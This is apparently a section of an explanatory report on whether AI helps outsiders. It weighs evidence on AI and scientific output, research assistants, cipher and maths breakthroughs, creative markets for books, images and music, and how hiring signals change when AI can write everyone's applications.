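Science has better records. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2025), by Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, uses 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online before journal review. They came from arXiv, which is mostly for physics, mathematics and computing, bioRxiv for biology, and SSRN for the social sciences. The researchers built software to identify abstracts that a chatbot had probably helped to write. They treated the month of a scientist's first such abstract as the month the scientist adopted AI, then compared the change in adopters' output with that of similar scientists who had no flagged abstracts.

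After researchers adopted AI, their output rose by 36% on arXiv, 53% on bioRxiv and 60% on SSRN. The gains were largest for people with Asian names at Asian institutions, at 43% on arXiv and about 89% on bioRxiv and SSRN. People with European names at institutions in English-speaking countries gained between 24% and 46%. Kusumegi and colleagues used names and institutions to guess who was writing in a second language, and argue that AI helps those people most because writing in English is hardest for them.

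In *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026) showed that dating AI adoption by a scientist's first flagged paper makes output appear to rise even if AI does nothing. If a scientist averages two papers a month and a detector flags 15% of papers at random, the month before the first flag will average only 1.7 papers. This is because that month has no flagged papers, which is more likely when the scientist publishes little. Output then returns to two, which looks like an 18% gain. If the detector flags 30% of papers, the false gain is 43%.

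Critics also reran the analysis with detectors that could not detect AI. *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026), the reply by Kusumegi and colleagues, tests the result in ways that avoid the flaw. The table gives the results as approximate percentages.

| Test | Apparent rise in output |
|---|---|
| Renault and colleagues: original method, with an AI detector | 43% |
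| Renault and colleagues: flag abstracts containing "data", "paper" or "find" | 45% |
| Renault and colleagues: flag papers at random | 35% |
| Renault and colleagues: AI detector, but on papers from before ChatGPT | 12% |
| Kusumegi and colleagues: rise beyond what random flags at the same rate produce | 13% to 20% |
| Kusumegi and colleagues: early 2024 against early 2022, with no comparison group | 17% to 25% |
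| Kusumegi and colleagues: comparison group that includes later adopters | 7% |

Flagging every abstract that contained the word "data" produced as large an apparent rise in output as flagging signs of AI use, which seriously undermines the original estimates. Some increase still seems to remain once the flaw is corrected. Kusumegi and colleagues accept that the flaw is real and say that none of their figures shows cause and effect, since scientists who take up AI may be the ones with more to write. If AI did raise output in this period, an increase of a tenth or a fifth is more believable than one of a third or more. The papers studied run only to June 2024, so the result is about early chatbots.

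The same flaw could exaggerate the advantage for second-language writers, and here the reply offers no defence, because it deals only with the overall rise. The false gain depends on how often the detector flags someone's papers. A group that uses AI for more of its writing will therefore seem to gain more from it, even if nobody gains anything. Such a difference in use exists. According to *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025), the share of sentences in biomedical papers that a detector attributed to AI rose from 3.8% in 2021 to 19.3% in 2024 in those countries, and from 5.7% to 17.1% in English-speaking ones. (The 2021 figures, from before ChatGPT, give an idea of how often detectors mistake human prose for a machine's.)

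Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch (2025) matched social and behavioural scientists who adopted AI with similar ones who didn't, and found that the adopters published more papers. Their summary in ProMarket, *GenAI is already boosting scientific output we should embrace it* (2026), reports no decline in quality and especially large gains for early-career researchers and people outside English-speaking countries. A tool that writes fluent English has very likely helped scientists who struggle with the language, but no one has established by how much.

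All of this evidence concerns people who were already scientists. Renault and colleagues, who replicated the original study as closely as they could, included only authors with at least four papers between 2018 and 2021. A physicist in Hanoi who goes from two papers a year to three has gained something valuable and may well have been underrated before, but the data don't include people who never got to study physics.

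### Are the extra papers any good?

Before chatbots, complex prose was a weak sign of a good paper. Kusumegi and colleagues measured complexity by the length of sentences and words, and found that preprints with more complex writing were more likely to be published in a journal or at a conference. Among papers written with AI, those with more complex writing were less likely to be published. They found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference. They attribute it to AI's ability to make weak work sound sophisticated, and worry that editors who can no longer judge by the prose will judge by the author's university instead.

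Another of their results is more encouraging for unknown researchers. After Microsoft added GPT-4 to its search engine, Bing, in February 2023, people who reached arXiv through Bing opened newer and less-cited work than people who came through Google, and 26% more books. Scientists who used AI also cited papers with slightly fewer citations, a difference of about 2%. People had feared that AI search would keep recommending the same classics, but so far it doesn't seem to.

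*Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024) is not evidence of who gains most from AI in a laboratory, though older articles about AI and inequality still cite it. It reported that AI greatly raised the output of a company's best materials scientists while barely helping the weakest. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where its author was a doctoral student, disowned the paper in May 2025 and said it had no confidence in the data.

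### Economists with and without assistants

Economics has the best records of which researchers had assistants. Many economists pay research assistants, usually recent graduates, to clean data and write code, and thank them by name in the paper. *Equalizing or Polarizing?* (2026), by Tianyu Jiang, a doctoral student at the University of Michigan, and Yuqing Wang, uses a survey of 227 academics and papers from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American network of invited economists. EconoTimes' *Study Links AI Exposure to Narrower Support Gap, Wider Seniority Gap* (2026) reports that after ChatGPT's release, economists without assistants had a higher proportion of their papers in leading journals. AI also seems to have narrowed the gap in output between economists with and without assistants, and widened the gap between senior and junior economists. There was only weak evidence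 that it changed the average number of working papers.

Junior economists used AI more and were more likely to use agents, but senior economists benefited more from it. Jiang and Wang's explanation is that AI does the routine work an assistant would have done, which helps people who couldn't afford one, but also increases the value of knowing which questions are worth asking, which favors senior economists. In their model, gaps can narrow at first and then widen if AI gets better at conceptual work.

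Their comparison has limits. Anyone who publishes with the NBER is already successful, so an NBER economist without an assistant is short of help only compared with other elite economists. And economists who took up AI early may differ in other ways from those who didn't.

*AI and the research assistant* (Fourie, 2026) seems at first to contradict them. Fourie compared papers by the same economist and found that those disclosing AI use thanked an average of 0.55 more assistants than those that didn't. A typical paper thanks 0.83. The whole difference came from papers that used AI for tasks like coding and data work, and there was no difference for papers that used it only for writing.

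Fourie's explanation is that people take on more work when each piece takes less time. Suppose an economist's study has ten parts and each takes an assistant ten hours, for 100 hours in all. If AI cuts the time to six hours a part, the assistant works 60 hours on the same study, or 120 if the economist doubles its size. So AI could do the work of an assistant for an economist who never had one, and give another economist's assistant more to do. The second effect is less certain, because ambitious projects may simply use more of both AI and assistants, and a team that carefully records its use of AI may also be more careful to thank the people who helped.

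Research assistant jobs are also one of the main ways into economics, because they give newcomers skill through training and recognition through a letter of recommendation. For *Is AI Replacing Human Research Assistants?*, Wallsten (2026) used AI to read the acknowledgements of all 11,718 NBER papers issued from 2018 to October 2026. Before ChatGPT's release, 40% of papers thanked an assistant, compared with 37% since. Economists who published in both periods thanked assistants three to five percentage points less often after ChatGPT's release than before it. The drop is small, but Wallsten points out that research takes years to appear, so the effects of the newest tools may not show yet. In the NBER's series on statistical methods, only 2 of 28 papers in 2026 thanked an assistant, while 8 disclosed AI use, but the sample is small and Wallsten noticed this result only after looking through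 every field.

Fourie found no decline in the share of papers crediting a research assistant across the institutional series combined, where it stayed between 27% and 32%. These credits don't show what the assistants did, however. Building a dataset from raw files teaches an assistant to spot when the numbers look wrong, but a year spent checking a model's code may not. Fourie suspects that the job could continue in name while teaching less.

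Randomised experiments would avoid the problem that keen people adopt AI first. Huang, Long and Pi (2025) registered one, *The Impact of Generative AI on Research Productivity*, with more than 400 students in economics-related fields, grouped beforehand by how well they wrote and searched the literature. Another, *Evaluating an AI-Powered Research Development Tool for Academic Productivity and Well-being* (2026), will follow mainly doctoral students and junior female economists until June 2028.

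### Codebreakers and mathematicians

Old ciphers provide some of the clearest cases of amateurs doing what specialists hadn't. In October 2026 the news agency AFP reported that Carter Church, an engineer, had used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said that month that people using AI had cracked most of the list since mid-September.

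The model did the work that used to take a codebreaker's training. A person still had to choose a cipher, supply the text and decide whether the result was right. Checking the result is unusually easy with a cipher, because only the right key produces a letter that makes sense. As in the experiments where weaker workers gained most, people could use the AI's answer without changing it.

Tomokiyo's list probably helped as well. The problems were already collected where anyone could find them, so a newcomer didn't need a professor to explain which were worth trying. People outside a field usually lack that guidance, and a list is an easy way to provide it in other subjects too. But if people solve everything on a list within a few weeks, it isn't open to newcomers for long, and the credit goes to whoever tried first. An engineer also isn't a typical example of someone whose circumstances kept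 them out of technical work.

Mathematics has changed even more than codebreaking. AI has proved many open conjectures. In *Will AI replace RAs/Professors/Economists?*, the economist Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026) says the most striking proof so far is of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that govern flowing liquids and gases. He quotes the mathematician Steven Strogatz, who thinks most of his colleagues are feeling grief. Strogatz also finds AI a very good tutor on problems outside his specialism, including Navier–Stokes, and amateurs can now use the same tutor.

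Amateurs who want to prove something new, rather than learn existing mathematics, may not have the same tools as the people making headlines. The proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, for example, came from a model that the public can't use, so AI may be adding to an existing advantage at the very top. Even where a publicly available model is good enough, the person's training matters more than it does with ciphers, because a false proof can look just like a true one to someone who can't follow it.

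Proof-checking software could remove part of that obstacle. If a model writes its proof in a language that a program such as Lean can check, an amateur doesn't have to judge each step. Somebody still has to make sure that the checked statement is the one mathematicians were asking about. That takes some knowledge of the field, though much less than finding the proof.

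## Is AI bringing new people into writing, music and other arts?

Cheap tools were bringing new people into the arts well before generative AI. A handful of New York publishers dominated book sales until about 2008, when Amazon's Kindle and its self-publishing service began letting writers sell directly to readers. According to Reimers and Waldfogel's *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (2026), the number of titles then grew substantially, self-published books won a significant share of the market, and many became bestsellers. Online distribution had a similar effect on music.

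Joel Waldfogel, an economist who studies digital media, attributes much of this to how hard it is to predict what people will like. Publishers can't reliably pick winners, so some books they reject do well once they are on sale. But a bestseller list has a fixed number of places, so when self-published authors got onto it, others dropped off.

Self-publishing made it cheaper to sell a book, but the author still had to write it. AI can do the writing too, so it may bring in both people who have something to say but lack technique and people who produce books in bulk to see what sells.

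### Story ideas from a chatbot

Doshi and Hauser (2024) ran the best-known experiment on AI and creative writing, reported in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*. They measured people's creativity with a word test, then asked them to write a very short story. Writers were randomly assigned to work alone, to have the option of one story idea from GPT-4, or to have the option of up to five. Six hundred other people rated the 293 stories and judged those by writers with access to AI ideas more creative, better written and more enjoyable. The gains were largest among writers who had scored lower on the word test.

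AI therefore narrowed the gap in performance, as it did in most workplace experiments. But AI supplied the idea and the person wrote the story, so the experiment shows that AI can help people who lack ideas. This is almost the opposite of helping people who have ideas but can't write.

The stories that drew on AI were also more alike. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, because each writer does better by using AI while readers get a narrower range of stories. That narrowing would reduce the value of bringing in new writers, since part of what they offer is experience that established writers don't have. Ghafouri (2025), in *The Variance Paradox*, argues that the sameness could be temporary, because once AI has put ideas from different fields into a common form, people can combine them more easily, but only if they select and rework what the AI gives them. Nobody has yet observed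 the recovery this theory predicts.

### Pictures without drawing

Image generators are a better test of whether AI helps people who lack technique, because the software does the drawing. Zhou and Lee, in *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art*, studied more than 4 million artworks by over 50,000 users of an online art platform. After artists started using image generators, their output doubled in the first month and then settled at about 25% above its old level, according to Boston University's *Generative AI, Human Creativity and Art* (2024). Their ratings rose by up to 50% over time. The subjects of their pictures became less novel on average, but their most novel pictures became more so.

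Zhou and Lee also found that artists who used AI to explore new ideas could win more favour from their peers, regardless of how original their earlier work had been. That fits the view that judgement becomes the scarce skill once a tool can produce drafts. But these artists were already posting art online, and artists who try a new tool may have been about to produce more anyway.

Evidence on newcomers comes from Pixiv, the largest website for art in the style of Japanese comics and animation. In October 2022 NovelAI, an AI writing service, added an image generator that was unusually good at this style and cost as little as $10 a month. By November, AI had made about 22% of new illustrations on the site. Yet Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, found that fewer than 0.5% of the creators already active there adopted AI. Most of the AI pictures therefore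 probably came from new people, though a few accounts can post many pictures.

Newcomers with AI can also sell their work. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) studied a large marketplace for stock images, the ready-made pictures that businesses and journalists license. In December 2022 the marketplace began to accept labelled AI images for some subjects but not others, such as those involving brand names, so the two groups could be compared. Where it accepted AI images, the number of active sellers rose by 88%, or about 940 a month, and total sales rose by 39%. Every image cost the same, so buyers weren't choosing AI for its price. The variety of images on sale also grew by roughly a third, whereas the short stories became less varied. One reason may be that image buyers want something their competitors haven't used.

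### Who is behind the new books?

Books have the most detailed records. The number of new English-language e-books on Amazon held steady at about 100,000 a month from 2020 to mid-2022 and passed 300,000 a month in late 2025. Reimers and Waldfogel ran detection software on the first 1,000 words of about 48,000 of them. The share containing AI text was close to zero before 2023 and rose above 60% during 2025.

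New authors used AI far more than returning ones. In eight smaller categories, more than 40% of books by authors who first published after 2022 contained AI text, compared with about 10% of books by returning authors. Among returning authors, the less successful were more likely to use AI.

Books with AI text attracted about 61% fewer reader ratings, which closely track sales, than other books in the same category and month. Most of the gap arises because authors who use AI tend to get fewer ratings anyway. When Reimers and Waldfogel compared books by the same author, the gap was about 35% in 2023, and it has since shrunk. On average, AI hasn't made an author's books more popular. The same-author comparison leaves out people who would never have finished a book without AI, who matter most for the question of latent talent.

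A flood of weaker books can add many above-average books to the market but few exceptional ones. Suppose 1,000 human-written books come out in a month, their appeal follows a bell curve, and AI adds 2,000 more that are one standard deviation less appealing on average. The number of books better than the average human-written one rises from 500 to about 817, but the number more than two standard deviations above that average rises only from 23 to 25. Reimers and Waldfogel found much the same pattern. In categories where releases grew fastest, the 200 most popular new books each month were no more popular than before, but the books ranked below them were more popular. They estimate that AI books raised the value readers got from new releases by 7% in 2025, a small gain given that output tripled.

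In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at self-published genre fiction, such as romance and thrillers. They ran detection software on the full text of 14,419 novels published between January 2023 and March 2026, leaving out books that had hardly sold.

| Novels by AI text detected | None | Up to 25% | More than 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
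| Share of novels | 62.9% | 17.1% | 20.0% |
| Share of copies sold | 71.7% | 16.2% | 12.1% |
| Share of revenue | 72.5% | 16.2% | 11.3% |
| Share of the best-selling 5% | 73% | 17% | 10% |

The shares in the table cover the whole period, so they don't show how rapidly AI use grew. By the spring of 2026, the novels with the most AI text made up about 20% of sales, up from almost nothing in early 2023. They also accounted for 31% of the new entries in the top 25 for each genre. Chakrabarty and colleagues built these rankings from their sample, so they aren't Amazon's own charts. Neither study of books measured whether the most popular authors' share of all sales has grown.

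Some of these authors publish in bulk. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a report that one author released more than 200 romance novels under 21 pen names in one year and sold about 50,000 copies, roughly 250 per title. But the highest earner in their data made $1.7 million before Amazon's cut from only eight AI-heavy books. Of the 824 authors they tracked from their first AI-heavy novel, 439 don't appear to have released another. Some of those may have had one story they wanted to tell, while others may have hoped for easy money and given up. Pen names make it even harder to tell the two groups apart.

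The successful AI novels also share more rare phrases with other books. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured how much of each book consisted of phrases found in at most five other books and nowhere in a vast sample of the internet. Such phrases made up 41.6% of the text in bestsellers with a lot of AI text, 37.2% in self-published bestsellers with none, and 19.1% in novels that had won or been nominated for major literary prizes. The overlap doesn't prove that anyone copied a particular book. The gap between the bestsellers without AI text and the prize-level novels is about four times as large as the gap between the two groups of bestsellers.

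### Songs that few people play

AI has greatly increased the number of music tracks, but there is little evidence yet that it has produced many musicians with listeners. The French streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new tracks on peak days, Wendel (2026) reports in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* on the company's website. The figure was 10,000 in January 2025, according to Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer* (2025).

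AI tracks get only 1% to 3% of streams on Deezer. The company says up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025, usually because someone used software to play the tracks and collect royalties. Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud* reports that the fraud rate across the whole catalogue was 8%. If AI tracks get 2% of streams and 85% of those are fake, real people listening to AI music account for about 0.3% of all streams. Deezer sells its detection software to other companies, so it has a reason to emphasise the problem. It also keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations, which must reduce their audience.

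People listen to some AI-generated music without knowing it. Wendel's *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (2026) reports that of about 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026, nearly 57% already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In the survey, 74% of streaming users thought they had none.

Deezer's upload figures cover only tracks made entirely by AI, so they don't show how many people write a song on a guitar and use AI to add drums or mix the recording. Such a person is a much better example of latent talent than a fraudster with thousands of tracks.

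### A hobby that became too easy

On October 15, 2026, the administrator of decomp.dev, who uses the name Encounter, announced that the website would close. It was one of the main meeting places for volunteers who decompile old video games, which means recreating a finished game's source code so that people can preserve the game, modify it or run it on new machines. The site hosted tools for this work and displayed each project's progress. A moderately large game used to take a group of volunteers several years.

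Encounter, quoted in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026), accepts that AI can greatly speed up the work if people guide it and review the code. But Encounter objects to people who take a half-finished project, have AI complete it and release their own version, often one that barely works, while the original volunteers are still working on it. Encounter also says the progress counter, which helped to motivate people when every fraction of a percent took real effort, has become "a hollow numbers game" for people who want to watch the figure rise.

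Like old ciphers, decompilation suits AI because software can check the result against the original. It is also open to newcomers. Earlier in 2026, in *Decomp Academy*, the programmer jackpriceburns described starting to decompile a favourite childhood game, having never really used the programming language C. Good teaching material was hard to find, so the programmer then built a free interactive course for other beginners. Optimists about AI hope for cases like this, but a single case does not show a trend.

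In a community like this, beginners met skilled people, learned from them and got credit for small contributions, all of which latent talent needs. Once newcomers can finish a game alone, others have less reason to teach them or notice their work. One site has closed, but Koebler points to an explosion of new projects on Reddit, so more people than ever may be rebuilding games, with less contact between them.

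### Taste, income and practice

Optimists argue that AI lets people with taste but no training make art. Tavares (2025), in *A Place for Human Talent in the AI Age*, writes for the International Monetary Fund that image and music generators let amateurs experiment and get feedback. Pessimists argue that AI removes the income and practice through which artists develop. Both can be true, because AI may help some people and harm others.

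Pessimists about artists' incomes have good evidence. At the stock-image marketplace, about 23% of the sellers who didn't use AI left, or 230 a month. If some of them moved to subjects where the marketplace still banned AI, the true loss was smaller. On Pixiv, Kim, Jin and Lee compared illustrators with comic artists, who faced less competition from early image generators because the generators couldn't draw the same character consistently from panel to panel. After NovelAI's image generator came out, illustrators' uploads fell by 10.1% relative to comic artists', and by 14.3% among those who linked to sites where they sold their work. Viewers also bookmarked fewer illustrations, and illustrators depend on that attention to attract paid subscribers.

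The evidence on writers' incomes is less clear. Chakrabarty and colleagues report that the number of novels selling in a quarter grew 19-fold while revenue grew only ninefold. These figures exaggerate the change because the sample contains only books released since January 2023, so it starts almost empty. If 100 novels came out every quarter, 1,300 would be on sale after 13 quarters even if AI had no effect, and the older ones would usually sell less than when they were new. In a fairer comparison, which covers only each book's first three months, novels without AI text earned less in 2025 than in 2023 in seven of eight genres. Revenue rose only in the combined fantasy and horror genre, which AI had reached least. This suggests that AI caused some of the decline elsewhere.

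Reimers and Waldfogel, however, found that authors who were publishing before ChatGPT have released more books since 2024. The two results are compatible if writers are producing more books and earning less from each. The studies also cover different markets, since Reimers and Waldfogel's eight categories include history, economics and travel as well as fiction.

The effect on practice is harder to measure. An illustrator who posts 10% less may be drawing less, or may be drawing for clients elsewhere. On Pixiv, posting fell most among the 1% who had posted the most, who are unlikely to be beginners. In stock images, though, the average quality of human-made images rose, which Goldberg and Lam take as a sign that the weakest sellers were leaving. Some of those sellers were probably still learning, and small sales may have paid for their time and equipment.

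Losing that money would most hurt people whose parents can't make up the difference, and people from working-class families were already much less likely than others to have creative careers. But none of these studies recorded the family background of the people who arrived or left, so AI could be making the arts either more or less open to poorer people. Making a first book or picture and offering it for sale has clearly become easier, but earning a living from the work while improving at it has probably become harder, both for newcomers and for the people they compete with.

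## How do outsiders get noticed and hired when AI can write for everyone?

A newcomer who has made a book, an app or a proof still needs someone else to take it seriously. Editors, employers and investors can't examine every stranger in depth, so they look for quick signs of quality, which economists call signals. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained that a signal is informative when a weak candidate needs more time, money or effort to get it than a strong one does, so that only strong candidates find it worth having.

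In an invented example, 100 people apply for freelance work. Ten have a credential, such as a famous employer on their CV, and five of those ten are able. The other 90 are outsiders, and 15 of them are able. A letter tailored to the job raises an applicant's chance of winning $500 of work by ten percentage points, so it is worth $50. An able applicant sees quickly what the job needs and writes the letter in an hour, while a weak one takes four hours. If everyone's time is worth $20 an hour, the letter costs an able person $20 and a weak person $80, so only able people write one. The employer receives 20 tailored letters, 15 of them from outsiders, and interviews ten of the writers.

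Suppose 100 people apply for a job, and ten of them have a credential. Half of those ten are able, compared with one in six of the outsiders. If AI can write a good, tailored letter for anyone in a minute, the employer can't tell from the letters who is able, so it interviews the ten with a credential.

| Invented example, ten interviews | Able people interviewed | Outsiders interviewed |
|---|---|---|
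| A tailored letter takes effort | 10 | 7 or 8 |
| AI writes everyone's letter | 5 | 0 |

Able outsiders are as good as they were before, but they now look like all the other outsiders. The switch to credentials also favors people with rich parents, because family wealth as well as ability makes a degree easier to get, whereas a good letter mainly takes time and thought.

### When better writing got people hired

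Letters and CVs can also hide talent, because some able people write badly. *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023) reports an experiment on 480,948 people who joined an online freelance marketplace in the summer of 2021. More than four fifths of those who then looked for work there came from countries where English isn't the main language. For a random half, software checked the short profile that serves as a CV and suggested corrections to spelling, grammar and style, but it couldn't write the profile for them.

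Employers were 8% more likely to hire people who had writing help, with a plausible range of 3% to 13%. The help improved the writing of the weakest writers most. Among people who found work, those who had help also earned 8.4% more per hour (10% in the published version), although that may partly reflect a change in who got hired.

After each job, employers privately rated the workers, and the two groups' averages were almost identical, at 8.84 and 8.835 out of ten. If good writing were mainly a signal of ability, the software should have led employers to hire worse workers, and the ratings should have been lower. Van Inwegen and colleagues conclude that clear writing helps employers see what an applicant can do, which for a programmer has little to do with spelling.

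The experiment helped half the newcomers, who were competing with everyone else, so some of the jobs they got might otherwise have gone to other people. The researchers couldn't measure this effect but expected it to be small. They thought it might even be welcome if established freelancers were the ones losing jobs, since newcomers find it hard to get a first job on these sites.

### When everyone could tailor a letter

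A chatbot goes further than a spelling checker, because it can write the parts of an application that used to show whether the applicant had read the job advertisement. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied what happened on Freelancer.com, a large website where people bid for one-off jobs by naming a price and writing a short proposal. Employers there get around 60 applications within a few minutes, Galdin says in Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*

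One study used a language model to grade how closely proposals for coding work fitted the job, covering about 960,000 proposals from before ChatGPT and a large sample from afterwards. Before ChatGPT, making a proposal one standard deviation more tailored improved the applicant's chances as much as cutting the price by $26, when bids ran from $30 to $250. By 2024, it helped only as much as a price cut of about $15. Tailoring had also helped employers identify good workers, because people who spent longer on a proposal tended to tailor it more and were more likely to complete the job with a five-star rating. After ChatGPT, well-tailored proposals no longer predicted good work.

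To estimate who loses, Galdin and Silbert built an economic model of the site and simulated a market without proposals, in which employers could see only the price and the applicant's public record. Employers in the simulation hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. This happened mainly because more able workers tended to charge more, and because ratings and other public information explained only about 3% of the differences in ability.

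These percentages are the model's estimates, not counts of actual hires. They probably overstate the change so far, because tailoring kept some of its value in the actual data. The simulated employers also can't respond to the loss of information, for example by interviewing more people.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied how employers on the same site, Freelancer.com, actually responded. In April 2023 the site gave members on its more expensive plans a button that wrote a tailored cover letter. The researchers examined 5.8 million bids for 114,244 jobs in the months before and after. Workers with the button sent more closely tailored letters, and those whose letters had been most generic improved most.

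The correlation between a well-tailored letter and a reply from the employer then fell by 52%, and the correlation with getting the job disappeared. This also hurt people who wrote their own letters. Tailoring lost 70% of its value for bids that used the button and 36% for bids that didn't. The 36% drop may have happened because employers couldn't tell the two kinds of bid apart, or because some people who didn't use the button were using ChatGPT.

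Employers gave 22% more weight to the site's reputation score, which summarises past jobs and reviews, when deciding whom to contact. This favours established freelancers over newcomers. But the score's weight in the final choice didn't change, and neither did pay or the overall number of interviews, hires and completed jobs. Cui, Dias and Ye didn't measure ability directly, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the simulated loss to the most able workers.

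Other employers may find it harder to adjust. The three economists point out that someone applying for a first job has no reviews for employers to consider. Freelancer.com also limits how many bids each member can send a month, from six on the free plan to 100 on the plan with the AI button, so the button didn't produce a flood of bids. Most employers don't limit applications, and LinkedIn reported that job applications rose by 45% in a year.

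Effort may still help applicants get hired, even when AI writes their letters. Applicants sent more than three quarters of their AI-written letters within a minute. When the same person spent about three minutes longer editing, their chance of getting the job was higher by about two thirds of the average chance. They may have edited more when a job suited them, though, so the editing itself may not have caused the difference.

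### Whose writing does AI improve most?

*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) shows that AI can make able people easier or harder to spot, depending on whether it improves experts' applications more than other people's. If AI improves everyone's pitch equally, or weak pitches a bit more, the difference between strong and weak pitches shrinks relative to the noise. Evaluators can pick out experts more easily if AI improves the experts' pitches much more, because the difference then grows.

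In experiments from 2023, 343 people wrote job applications or start-up pitches. Each wrote about one field they had worked in and one they hadn't, first alone and then with ChatGPT. Another 801 people with hiring or investing experience read these texts, knowing which ones were written with ChatGPT, and estimated how likely each writer was to have worked in the field. For the ChatGPT texts, their errors were 4% to 9% larger and they were 6% to 9% more willing to pay for additional information, such as a background check.

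Evaluators judged writers from non-English-speaking countries more accurately when the writers used ChatGPT. This is probably because an entrepreneur who has spent years in education knows what a good pitch about schools should contain and can tell ChatGPT, even in poor English, while someone without that experience gets a fluent but empty pitch. AI uncovers the experienced entrepreneur's talent, as it does for the poor drafter with good judgement in the drafting example. The experiment used paid volunteers from an online panel and an early ChatGPT, so the result needs repeating with real employers and newer models, which might give the inexperienced writer a convincing pitch too.

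Recruiters for permanent jobs may not care much about polish. In *Labor Market Signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues invited 137 students at two Dutch universities to write a cover letter for an entry-level job at Philips, PwC, Rabobank or VodafoneZiggo in spring 2024. A random half could use ChatGPT 3.5. Recruiters from those companies, who didn't know about the experiment, rated the letters written with ChatGPT more than 0.2 standard deviations higher, and the weaker applicants gained most. But the recruiters were no more likely to want to interview the applicants who had used it.

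The recruiters cared mainly about the applicant's motivation and about clarity. Students repeatedly asked ChatGPT to improve the passage on why they wanted the job, but it barely helped. ChatGPT cut grammatical mistakes by 39%, but its longer words made the letters harder to read. A newer model might write a more persuasive account of an applicant's motivation, and recruiters would then lose that clue too.

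In a second experiment, 401 recruiters did no better than chance at identifying which letters came from students with ChatGPT. When the researchers told them, they liked the best letters written without it more. It would therefore help able applicants if employers knew who had worked unaided, but employers can't tell from the letter.

### Interviewing everybody

Employers could instead ask applicants to do something still hard to fake, such as talking through a problem or sitting a test. They have mostly saved this for a short list because interviews take staff time. In the invented example, an employer who could interview all 100 applicants could find the 20 able ones without letters or credentials. AI interviewers make interviewing everyone practical, which may be the best hope for outsiders whom a CV would rule out.

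*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) reports the largest trial. According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, a recruitment firm received 70,884 applications and randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible ones to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision, using the interview and a standardised test. The results, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025), were not what professional recruiters had expected. Applicants interviewed by AI got 12% more job offers than those interviewed by humans, 18% more of them started work, and 17% more were still there after 30 days.

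Jabarian and Henkel also found no fall in the productivity of the people hired. They think the AI did better because its interviews were more consistent. Many recruiters ask different questions in different ways, so a candidate's result depends partly on which recruiter they get. The AI removes some of that luck.

More job offers don't necessarily go to different kinds of people. If a firm hires 112 people instead of 100 and the extra 12 went to the same universities as the rest, outsiders have gained very little. But AI interviews may help them more than that. *Better Together* (2025) suggests that reports from these interviews may be especially informative when firms recruit for early-career technical jobs, because a young person's CV shows so little.

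An AI interviewer could also create a new barrier. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* warns that a fluent conversation may reward a style of speaking that is irrelevant to the job and that people learn from their family and school. Remote interviews may become easier to fake, since a candidate could have another AI suggest the answers. A supervised test or a few days of paid trial work should stay hard to fake for longer, though both cost the employer more.

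### What gatekeepers did when submissions surged

Few editors can interview their authors, so some have restricted who may submit. The best-documented case is the preprint site arXiv. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), a notice on arXiv's blog, reports that the site received 20,569 papers in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 papers led to almost 9,000 requests for help to the staff and volunteer moderators who screen them.

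First-time arXiv submitters used to need only an email address from a university or another reputable institution. Since 21 January 2026, an established arXiv author in the same field has had to endorse them (Library Learning Space, 2026). The chair of arXiv's editorial council attributed the change to a rise in fraudulent submissions. Mathematics has separate rules, under which authors may be endorsed automatically if they have both an institutional email address and an earlier paper that a co-author submitted (arXiv, *Math Endorsement*).

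In October arXiv also began limiting everyone to two submissions a month and three under consideration at a time, with rejected papers counting towards the total. It calls the limit a stopgap while it improves its moderation. Authors who leave obvious traces of unchecked AI text, such as a chatbot's note to fill in the real numbers, face a one-year ban. After the ban, a peer-reviewed journal or conference has to accept their papers before arXiv will, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*.

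| arXiv's rule | Depends on affiliation? | Depends on knowing someone? |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement for first-time submitters | Not any more | Yes, an established author |
| Automatic endorsement in mathematics | Yes | Yes, a co-author |
| Two submissions a month | No | No |
| Ban for unchecked AI text | No | No |

arXiv's endorsement rule is the biggest barrier to outsiders. A doctoral student can ask a supervisor for an endorsement, but a self-taught engineer who has proved something with AI may not know a single mathematician. In *Open Letter* (2026), an independent researcher argues that the requirement puts such people at a structural disadvantage, and reports that arXiv refused to make an exception. The old rule, which required an institutional email address, was no fairer to them. The new rule depends less on where people work and more on whom they know, which may help a retired physicist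 with old colleagues but not someone who never had colleagues in the field.

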